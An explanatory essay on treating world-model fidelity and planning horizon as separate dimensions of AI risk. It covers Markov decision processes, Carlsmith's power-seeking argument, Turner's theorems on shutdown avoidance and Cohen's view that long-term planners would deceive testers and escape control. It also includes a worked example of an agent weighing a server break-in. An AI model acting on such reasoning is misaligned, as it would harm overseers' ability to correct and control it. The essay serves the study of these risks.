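# Measuring World-Model Fidelity and Planning Horizon as Separate Dimensions of AI Risk

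## What world-model fidelity and planning horizon mean

A world model is whatever in an AI system lets it predict how the world will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Its fidelity is how closely those predictions match what happens. Fidelity has to be judged for a particular domain and kind of question, since a model that predicts tomorrow's rainfall very well can be useless for predicting next year's elections. A system's planning horizon is how far into the future consequences still affect its choice of action. Many arguments about dangerous AI rely on both properties, but evaluators often summarize a system's progress with one number for general ability. It is an open question whether the arguments need both properties, whether anyone can measure the two separately, and whether the two measurements would predict harm better than the single number does.

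A system can have either property without much of the other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a forecaster, called Scientist AI, that would have a very good world model and almost no horizon. One part of it would generate causal theories that explain the data, and another part would use those theories to put probabilities on the answers to questions. By design it has no lasting goals and no long-term plans, and computing probabilities is the only thing it does. (The proposal also discusses how such a system might turn into an agent anyway.)

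An example of the opposite case would be software that runs a city's reservoir with the aim of having it full in 2060, but wrongly predicts that the snowmelt will arrive in autumn instead of spring. Its planning horizon is more than thirty years, but because of this error it opens the gates at the wrong time every spring while pursuing its goal for 2060.

### The Markov decision process

The usual way to separate these properties on paper is the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. For the reservoir it would consist of:

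- a set of states $S$: the water level, the snow on the mountains, the date;
- a set of actions $A$: how far to open the gates today;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that tomorrow's state is $s'$ if today's state is $s$ and the agent takes action $a$;
- a reward $R$, a number that the agent receives after each step and that encodes its goal;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this one's.

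"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of the return, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

With $\gamma$ near 0 the agent is short-sighted, and with $\gamma$ near 1 a distant reward counts almost as much as an immediate one.

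A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed. Agents rarely see the whole state. The reservoir software's gauges, for example, miss most of the snow. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a policy as a mapping from the task and the whole history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible action.

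In these terms, a world model is the agent's approximation $\hat{P}$ of $P$. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto define a model as anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. This includes both models that give the probability of every possible next state and simulators that produce one sample future at a time. $\hat{P}$ need not be complete. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires only that it represent the aspects of experience that useful prediction and control depend on.

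A planner compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks one. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, call the world model "descriptive" and the planner "normative", and they exclude the policy, reward and discount factor from the world model. Engineers can use different planners with the same dynamics, and a weather emulator is a world model with no planner. Some agents have no explicit planner either. Developers can train a policy directly on human demonstrations, or by trial and error, without building a separate $\hat{P}$, though Zhu adds that such a policy often has to capture some of the dynamics implicitly to act well.

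Fidelity is how closely $\hat{P}$ matches $P$, and horizon, in its basic sense, is set by $\gamma$. An engineer could raise $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 without changing any predictions, or scramble the predictions without changing $\gamma$. In a trained system, however, fidelity and horizon may not vary independently.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use "world model" more narrowly in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, to mean an internal representation of the world's current state that a simple function can read out of the network. They leave the effects of actions for later work. They point out that a lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without containing a world model in their sense. Under the broader definition, the table does count as a world model, and its fidelity within tic-tac-toe is perfect. The choice of definition matters when asking whether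 good predictions will continue on untested inputs, because a lookup table can't predict anything outside its entries.

### Kinds of fidelity

A world model's easiest task is predicting the next step, meaning what happens immediately after a given action in a given state. Predicting many steps is harder because each prediction becomes the input to the next one. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one error ruins every step after it, then it gets a hundred steps in a row right only about 37% of the time. Chu and colleagues treat one-step and many-step prediction as different levels of capability. Their "predictor" is accurate over one step, and their "simulator" produces long futures that stay coherent, respond sensibly to changes of action and follow the laws of the domain, such as the laws of physics, the rules of a computer program or the norms of a social group. Meeting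 one of these three requirements does not guarantee meeting the others.

A model may also have to infer facts that it can't observe. The standard tool is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state given the history so far. Zhu describes updating it in two steps. The model first applies the transition function to yesterday's probabilities to get a forecast for today, then corrects the forecast with today's observation using Bayes' rule. Suppose the reservoir software gives a 10% chance that the dam has a leak, and that a pressure alarm sounds on 80% of days with a leak and on 10% of days without one. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a leak should rise to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. Software that raises it to 95% has poor fidelity about the leak, even if it forecasts the water level well.

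A model that predicts observations accurately can still be wrong about the effects of an intervention. In records from a heated house, the boiler runs hardest on the coldest days. A model trained on those records could accurately guess the outdoor temperature from the boiler's activity, yet wrongly predict that turning the boiler on in July would make the weather cold. According to Zhu, models that learn from passive data such as video, with no record of who did what, average over the behaviour in the data, which limits their use for planning. To test how well a model distinguishes the effects of different actions, Chu and colleagues suggest starting it twice from the same state, with two action sequences that differ at a single step, and measuring how far the predicted futures diverge.

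A world model can also cover the system's own situation, including whether it is in a test or in real use, what tools it has, and what its operators will do if it fails. Researchers call this knowledge situational awareness. Formally, these facts are more hidden parts of the state, but in practice a system could model chemistry very well and still have a very poor model of its own situation. The Scientist AI proposal deliberately rules out situational awareness. Joseph Carlsmith's term "strategic awareness" covers a related kind of knowledge, world models accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power.

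A perfect prediction score can be worthless if the prediction target is badly chosen. Zhu gives the example of a network that turns every input into the same constant and then correctly predicts that constant every time. Zhu proposes a stricter standard called control sufficiency, which a representation meets if an agent relying on it can do as well as one with access to the full history. Fidelity then depends on the decisions being made, so a model that meets the standard for flood control may not meet it for managing drinking water.

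### Kinds of horizon

"Long-horizon" has at least three uses in AI research, and an agent can be long on one and short on another.

The objective determines how far ahead consequences count. A discount factor gives later rewards gradually less weight, while a fixed number of steps $T$ excludes everything after step $T$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that other formulations drop discounting and rate a policy by its average reward over an endless run.

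Searching more steps ahead takes more computation. With ten possible actions at each step, there are already a million possible six-step sequences. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) formalizes search depth as the effective planning window, the smallest number of steps of lookahead that is enough for optimal choices in a given environment. An agent's search can cover far fewer steps than the span over which consequences matter to its choices. In model predictive control, a method from engineering, the agent plans a limited number of steps, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and replans. It can also add an estimate of all the reward beyond the last step it searches. A policy that has learned from rewards a hundred steps away may do no search at all when it acts.

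The length of task an agent can complete is distinct from both its world-model fidelity and its planning horizon. A thermostat can regulate a house for years while responding only to the current temperature, and a person can spend a minute buying a bond that matures in thirty years. The best-known measure of task length is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. This measure doesn't by itself show how far ahead the agent plans.

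As a rule of thumb, a discount factor $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The weights on future rewards, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ they add up to 10, so an endless stream of one unit per step is worth as much to the agent as ten undiscounted units. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives another interpretation, in which the agent doesn't discount but the process ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The probability that the process is still running after $k$ steps is then $\gamma^k$, the same as the discount weight on a reward $k$ steps ahead, and the expected duration is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

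The rule gives a scale and shouldn't be taken for a wall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses it to assign $\gamma = 0.99$ a horizon of 100 steps and describes the agent as almost ignoring rewards beyond that. This is too strong for rewards just past the line, since a reward 100 steps later still keeps 37% of its weight. It takes about 460 steps to get down to 1%. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* defines an alternative, the number of steps after which half of the total weight is used up, and it comes out roughly a third shorter:

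| $\gamma$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Steps to half the weight | $1/(1-\gamma)$ if a step is one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 10 hours |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 20 hours |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | about 4 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | about 6 weeks |

The last column is there because $\gamma$ corresponds to a length of time only once the step length is known. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a machine that makes a decision every hour and should have a 70% chance of still running after 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 hours, so the matching discount factor is about 0.999998, which rounded to two decimals would be 1.00, meaning no discounting. By the rule of thumb, this discount factor gives a horizon of about 56 years.

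Changing $\gamma$ alone can change what an agent does, and raising it further can reverse that change. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the return is only 4.5, because the agent hardly counts the 50. It rises to 12.5 at $\gamma = 0.5$, then falls back to 4.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$, because the agent now counts the loss too. The agent takes the right branch at intermediate values of $\gamma$ and the left branch at both extremes, even though its knowledge of the fork stays the same.

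An experimenter can look up $\gamma$ in the code of a small agent like this one, but has to test a large language model to find out how far ahead it plans. The model's developers may have used a discount factor during training, but that is a setting of the training algorithm, not of the finished model.

### Capability and propensity

A single capability score usually rests on a simple statistical picture. Each system has one ability, $\theta$, and each test item has a difficulty, $b$. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the common form from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many human exams:

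$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $a$ sets how sharply an item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If $a = 1$ and its ability is two units higher, it succeeds 88% of the time. Statisticians estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of who passed what, and composite indices pool many benchmarks in a similar spirit. If one $\theta$ has to cover everything, an agent that fails long tasks because it predicts badly and an agent that fails them because it gives later steps little weight can end up with the same mark.

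In this picture, more ability never lowers the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues contrast capabilities (what a system can do) with propensities (what it tends to do). Too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. In their example, a system chooses between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The middle option is worth the most on average, \$15. A reckless system chooses the \$500 gamble, and a system slightly too averse to risk takes the \$10. To model this, they replace the rising curve with a hill-shaped one. The chance of success is high while the propensity lies between a lower and an upper limit, and falls on both sides. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the hill becomes the ordinary capability curve.

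World-model fidelity, depth of search and the length of task that an agent can complete all fit the capability side of this division fairly well, but how far ahead the agent gives weight to consequences does not. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes temporal discounting, the decline in a reward's value as its delay increases, among 28 propensities that it puts on a common scale from −3 to +3. No level of discounting is best in general, since an agent whose job is to stop a leak tonight has little use for a thirty-year view. A planning horizon in this sense would therefore be a different kind of quantity from the capability score it was meant to supplement.

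The two dimensions are harder to separate in practice than in theory. An agent that gives great weight to the year 2060 but can't predict anything past next week will behave much like an agent that doesn't care about 2060. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues faced the same difficulty when measuring risk aversion and other propensities, so they wrote questions easy enough that a wrong answer would more likely come from the propensity than from a lack of ability. It is less obvious how to write such questions for planning horizons, since the distant future is seldom easy to predict.

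## What arguments about dangerous AI assume about each

Better predictions make an AI system more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon, but less likely to cause an accident. A longer planning horizon hardly matters to the weapon-builder, but it can make an accident worse and is central to the argument that AI systems will seek power.

### Misuse, accidents and automated research

Suppose someone wants to make a nerve agent and asks a language model for help. The person supplies the goal and the patience to work on it for months. The model only has to predict the chemistry well. It needs no goals, no planning horizon and no knowledge of its own situation. It may not even have to predict many steps ahead, because the person can report the result of each step and ask what to do next, which keeps small errors from compounding.

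The model could also write a plan covering the next five years without aiming at anything five years away. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a text predictor that continues the prompt "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan". He doesn't count it as a planning agent, because it isn't using the plan to choose actions that promote an objective of its own. This distinction makes no difference for misuse, since a person who reads the plan can carry it out.

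In accidents, the danger comes from low fidelity. Carlsmith describes a system that trades shares to make money, as its designer intended, but loses money because it is wrong about which prices will rise. He classes this behaviour as unintended but not misaligned, since the objective was fine and only the beliefs were false. A longer horizon can make the same mistake more expensive. When a share's price drops, a trading system that counts only this week's results has a reason to sell. A system that counts the next ten years and wrongly predicts a recovery has a reason to hold on and even buy more, because it treats today's loss as an investment.

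How long a system runs without supervision also matters, whatever its planning horizon. A thermostat doesn't plan, but one with a faulty sensor can let the pipes freeze if nobody checks it all winter.

In the argument about automated AI research, systems able to do researchers' work would speed up the development of more capable systems, perhaps until people could no longer check the results. Such a system would have to predict which experiments are worth running and complete long pieces of work. Whether it would also have to aim far ahead depends on how the laboratory divides the work, since managers could keep the long-term goals to themselves and assign jobs that take a day each. Carlsmith accepts that short-sighted systems could do sub-tasks, including writing long-term plans, but he expects competition to push people to automate more and more of the long-term work itself. Short-sighted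 research systems could also help build successors that aren't short-sighted.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

The argument from power-seeking needs more of both properties than the others do. An AI system whose objectives differ from what its designers intended will often be in a position where more money, more computing power or protection against shutdown would help it achieve them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals have reason to want the same means. Carlsmith turns the argument into six premises that end in an existential catastrophe by 2070. He put the overall probability at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The premises are about systems that meet three conditions:

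- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** It uses models of the world to work out plans that serve its objectives, and it carries those plans out.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models are accurate enough to show what gaining and keeping power over people and the real world would lead to.

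Strategic awareness is world-model fidelity in one domain, power. Carlsmith's rough test is whether a system could use its models to predict, as well as a person could, what would happen if it resisted being switched off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, meets the planning condition but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. He thinks self-driving cars lack it too. A system that knows a great deal about power also lacks strategic awareness if it doesn't use that knowledge when it makes plans.

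Agentic planning matches planning horizon less exactly. An agent has to plan to have much of a horizon, but Carlsmith sets no minimum length, so a system that plans a single action can qualify. He also says the objectives needn't be long-term. He discusses the effect of time horizon when he considers "myopic" agents, which have short-term objectives. A longer horizon gives an agent more time to acquire and use power. It also makes temporary sacrifices worthwhile, such as behaving well during training to reach deployment.

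A system's objectives matter separately from its world model and its planning horizon. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, and none to town B. This is misaligned and harmful, but the system isn't trying to gain more control. He allows that a system could have bad objectives, make long plans and accurately predict how power would help it, yet never consider plans for getting power, perhaps because training had discouraged them. He suspects that such a system would be hard to build, since it would have to keep ignoring something useful according to its own world model.

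AI agents can learn to seize resources with very little strategic awareness. When OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to lock movable blocks and ramps in place so that the seekers couldn't use them. The agents got no reward for touching the objects. Carlsmith cites this as an early sign of instrumental convergence, though he says it's unclear how much planning the agents did. Their environment was small enough that they could control its resources without knowing anything about people or institutions.

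### A choice between one reward now and many later

A small calculation shows how horizon and belief combine. An agent has two options. Option A pays 1 now. Option B pays nothing now but, if it works, pays 0.5 at every step from the next one onward, forever. Option A might be finishing today's job, and B might be spending the time on breaking into a server that would speed up every later job. The agent's model gives B a probability $p$ of working, and B pays nothing if it fails. The expected value of B is

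$$p\,(0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + 0.5\gamma^3 + \dots) = p \times \frac{0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

and the agent prefers B when this is more than 1.

| $\gamma$ | Value of B if it is certain to work | Probability $p$ above which the agent prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | none is high enough |
| 0.7 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 0.02 |

At $\gamma = 0.7$ the agent chooses B only if it is nearly sure of success, while at $\gamma = 0.99$ a 3% chance is enough. An agent with $\gamma$ below two-thirds never chooses B, however good its model is.

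The $p$ in the formula is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. Whether the break-in works depends on the server and on whether the agent's model is accurate enough to find a method that succeeds. Suppose agents X, Y and Z all have $\gamma = 0.9$. X has an accurate model and a method that works 60% of the time, and it predicts 60%. Y has a poor model and a method that works 5% of the time, but it also predicts 60%. Z has the same method as Y and correctly predicts 5%. If a hundred copies of each agent face the choice, every copy of X and Y attempts the break-in, and about sixty copies of X and five copies of Y succeed. No copy of Z tries. With $\gamma = 0.7$, none of the three agents would try.

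Y's false belief therefore raises the number of attempts from zero to a hundred. An underestimate would have the opposite effect, since a copy of X that wrongly predicted 5% would never use its good method. Whether Y is less dangerous than X depends on how much damage a failed attempt does. If a failed break-in destroys the server's data, Y might do more harm than X.

The example also shows why adding a fidelity score and a horizon score together could mislead. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.9 completely changes X's and Y's behaviour but has no effect on Z's. The kind of fidelity also matters, because Y and Z differ only in how accurately each predicts its own chance of success.

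### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the argument for Markov decision processes. Instead of picking one goal, they considered how an agent with an optimal policy would behave under many different reward functions. They define the power of a state as how well such an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions:

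$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected return available from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front converts the discounted total into an average per step.

In their main example, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, and it can't reverse any of these choices. Each room has two spots. In the right-hand room the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left-hand room it can stay at one spot but has to leave the other after a single step. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward it finds there. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the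 average of the larger of two random numbers. For the spot in the left-hand room where the agent can stay, power depends on the horizon, and is 0.65 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A short-sighted agent cares mostly about the next step, when it can still choose either spot. A far-sighted agent that prefers the other spot can be there only every second step.

The proof starts with any reward function that makes going left better than going right. Exchanging the rewards of matching places in the two rooms makes going right better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, but some that favour right have no partner that favours left, because the right-hand room offers one more possibility. In this sense, going right is optimal for "most" reward functions.

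The swapping argument works at every $\gamma$, but only if the paths on one side contain an exact relabelled copy of the paths on the other. Turner and colleagues describe this as hard to satisfy. Their more widely applicable theorem sets $\gamma$ to 1, so that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run and only the states where it can end up matter. Suppose it could stay forever in any of a thousand states, including shutdown. If the rewards are shuffled among those states, shutdown gets the highest reward in a thousandth of the shuffles. In the two-room example, the horizon has a milder effect. With random rewards, shutting down is optimal a third of the time at $\gamma = 0$, when only the next state's reward counts, and about 24% of the time at $\gamma = 1$.

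Real agents would more likely have a $\gamma$ slightly below 1, where the proofs cover less. An action that leads to strictly more power at $\gamma = 1$ still does so when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, but Turner and colleagues leave open whether optimal agents would usually take it. They only conjecture that agents with $\gamma$ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. In one environment from their appendix, with $\gamma = 1$ and random rewards, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and its alternative to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time because it is a detour for most reward functions.

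An optimal policy takes full account of how the environment works, so the theorems in effect assume perfect fidelity. Another appendix drops this assumption in an example where the agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to two final states, both easy to reach. The right door leads to three, but two of them each require one specific action out of a number of actions with ten billion digits. With random rewards and full knowledge, the right door has a power of 3/4 and the left door 2/3. An agent that hasn't found the two special actions can reach only one final state on the right, worth 1/2 on average, so the left door offers it more power. Better fidelity alone would make the agent change doors. It also raises the agent's power at the start, from 1/2 when it acts at random to 3/4 when it knows about three of the five final states and 5/6 when it knows about all of them.

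The theorems also require a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. It extended the results to "retargetable" decision-making procedures, roughly those that someone can direct toward different outcomes by changing their settings. This matters for real systems because developers value training methods that they can direct toward many different tasks.

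### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power helps with many goals but denies that this is enough to make agents dangerous. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks the argument needs a much stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", which says that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

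Thorstad then argues that the theorems don't support that claim. They suggest that many agents would avoid shutdown, which would make a dangerous agent hard to stop, but they don't show that agents would be dangerous. The step from keeping options open to taking resources from humans is only a conjecture. Thorstad borrows a reply to it from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow: disempowering humans could also close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Gallow's wider position as the view that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards particular choices but don't guarantee that it will make them.

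Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, each something like counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the environment, so by the theorem's standard most reward functions favour going there. If so, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If a sensible agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as about equally worthless, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, both here and in the original result about shutdown. This objection seems right as far as it goes, because the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, and the mathematics doesn't determine which divisions matter to a real agent.

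His last objection is that shuffled reward functions tell us little about the agents people will build. Someone who helps an old lady across the street is not lucky to have avoided the opposite values, even though swapping two numbers would produce them. Training doesn't pick goals at random either. Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Carlsmith argues that good intentions may not be enough because much of machine learning searches for systems that score well in training, and a system can score well while pursuing something else. For example, if every training maze has a green arrow at the exit, the system may learn to look for green arrows.

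As evidence that language models are less prone to this, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up cancer research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about agents, because it shows that the model can predict which answer people would find acceptable, which is a kind of fidelity. Carlsmith had already argued that a capable system would probably understand what people want, and that the difficulty is getting it to pursue that.

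Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence claim without relying on discounted rewards. His agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events and care only about the final outcome, which counts in full however many steps away it is. He compares positions by the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about from each. If an agent can bring about everything from position 1 that it could from position 2, and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose position 1. If position 1 expands the possibilities in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

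Tarsney also applies this to information. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can still do everything it could do before, and may be able to do more. Agents with very different goals therefore have a reason to improve their world models. An evaluator who finds poor fidelity in a long-horizon agent can't assume that the fidelity will stay poor.

Most real choices close some options and open others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position 1, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position 2, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one prefers position 1, where it is certain to be satisfied, to position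 2, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers position 2, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. An observer who doesn't know which type of agent it is can't tell which position it would choose.

Convergence predicts an agent's behavior better when the agent has a real chance of nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. Tarsney expects it to predict much less in a world with many competing agents, where grabbing for power has serious downsides and usually fails. He also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce anyone else's. If everyone in a group of friends would go along with anyone's choice of pizza toppings, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

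### Removing the goals or limiting the horizon

If power-seeking needs both an accurate world model and long-term goals, removing either one might prevent it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors, proposes a system called Scientist AI that keeps the world model but has no goals. It is meant to express its uncertainty rather than give overconfident answers. The paper suggests using it to speed up scientific research, including research on AI safety, and as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the operators could block anything above a chosen limit. Scientist AI's high fidelity would then reduce the risk from agents with long horizons.

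A guardrail like this has to predict harm over a long enough period. If it predicts only a week ahead, it will allow an action whose damage appears after a year. The predictor therefore needs an accurate model of the distant future, even though it has no goals for that future.

A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* doubted that such a system would stay free of self-knowledge and goals. The commenter argued that a sufficiently powerful generator of hypotheses would probably form some about itself, and that mismatches between its world model and reality could produce something equivalent to persistent goals, even if it had no hidden goals and never made an inaccurate prediction. Accurate predictions can still influence events when they are self-fulfilling. If a trusted system forecasts a bank run, depositors may withdraw their money and make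 the forecast true. If it forecasts calm, that may come true as well. Since either forecast could prove accurate, something other than accuracy determines which one the system gives, and therefore affects what happens to the bank.

Bengio also co-wrote *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes restricting agents with long horizons. Its main concern is reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than humans. If people reward such an agent for its work but might later withhold the rewards, an agent that maximises its reward over many years could do better by securing the supply for itself and preventing anyone from interrupting it. In the calculation above, this would be an option B with a very large payoff. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people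 and escape their control, however developers build them.

Cohen and colleagues also think that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. Carlsmith argues that an agent may have a reason to deceive its testers if passing the test would help it achieve its goals later. The agent would need enough world-model fidelity to recognise what the testers want and a long enough planning horizon to make waiting worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their proposal also includes mandatory reporting and production controls.

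The proposal singles out long-term planning, but the phrase "sufficiently capable" also implies fidelity. The reservoir software that plans for 2060 but gets the snowmelt wrong has a very long horizon, yet it doesn't threaten anyone's control over it. Michael Cohen's theoretical work also combines the two properties. According to LawZero's profile, he has found that, under several assumptions, advanced algorithms that explicitly plan over the long term with a learned model of the world would probably interfere with some of the observations they receive, and would compete with people for resources to protect that interference.

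To enforce such a rule, a regulator would have to recognise a long-term planner, but it can't read a discount factor off a finished language model. Controls on resources avoid that problem, but they could also restrict a large system with no long-term goals, such as Scientist AI, if it took similar resources to build. *Position* (2025) suggests that regulation could also be based on the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously. An inspector could count those actions more easily than measure a discount factor, though a long sequence doesn't by itself show that the agent has a distant goal.

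Carlsmith thinks that short planning horizons might well help, but he sees problems with relying on them. People will want AI systems to take over long-term projects, such as running companies and managing scientific experiments. Training an agent on tasks with many sequential steps also seems likely to give it longer-term objectives by default, whether or not the developers want this. And how long a horizon is safe depends on what an agent can do in that time. An hour is harmless for a slow system, but perhaps not for one that can copy itself onto thousands of computers within the hour.

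### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even if developers build a predictor with no goals, someone else can add software that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. Tarsney makes this point about language models, which he describes as not particularly agentic on their own. A user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and updates it with feedback from the environment.

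This would also work with a system that only answers questions about probabilities. The harness lists some possible actions and queries the system for the probability of reaching the goal after each one. It carries out the action with the highest probability, records the result and repeats the process. The agent's world-model fidelity comes from the predictor, but its planning horizon comes from the wording of the question, so changing "by next Friday" to "by 2060" would lengthen the horizon without any retraining.

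How well this works depends on how accurately the predictor forecasts the effects of interventions. A model trained on passive records may get these wrong, like the one that predicted the boiler would cool the weather. Long horizons are harder still, because the predictor must distinguish the effects that different actions today would have decades from now. If it gives every action the same 30% chance of achieving the goal by 2060, the harness has no basis for choosing among them.

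Scientist AI's supporters can reply that somebody has to write the harness, choose its goal and connect it to tools, so a developer could reduce the risk by controlling who has access to the predictor and which questions it will answer. That would turn much of the danger from power-seeking back into a problem of misuse. Because the harness is separate from the predictor, tests of the predictor alone can't establish the planning horizon of every agent that someone might build from it.

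## Theorems that link model accuracy and horizon

An engineer who builds a harness around a predictor can choose almost any planning horizon for it, but a longer horizon doesn't always give better results, even if the engineer cares about the distant future. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) shows that an agent with a poor world model can do better by planning over a shorter horizon. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals with many sub-goals must have learned an accurate world model.

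### Why a poor model favours a short horizon

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two horizons. The evaluation horizon is part of the problem, and its discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, determines how much later rewards count in the agent's final score. The planning horizon is a setting of the planning algorithm, with its own discount factor, $\gamma$, and an engineer can shorten it. For example, a town might judge its reservoir software on forty years of water supply but have it plan only one season ahead.

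If the model is perfect, the only reason to shorten the planning horizon is to save computation. Real agents usually estimate their models from limited data. The agent in this paper treats its estimate as exact and follows the policy that is best under that estimate. Its planning loss is how much worse this policy does than the best possible one in the real environment. Both policies are scored with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, starting from the state where the gap between them is largest.

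A shorter horizon can reduce this loss for the same reason that a simple curve often predicts new data better than a complicated one. Someone who chooses among many candidates using little data is likely to pick one that fits the noise. Jiang and colleagues count the candidates by fixing the states, actions and rewards and asking which policies could be optimal under some transition function. At $\gamma = 0$ the only candidate (if there are no ties) is the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in every state, and mistakes about where actions lead can't affect that choice. As $\gamma$ rises, an action with a poor immediate reward might be worth taking for where it leads, so more policies become candidates. For a large enough $\gamma$ there are at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of them, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is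 at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

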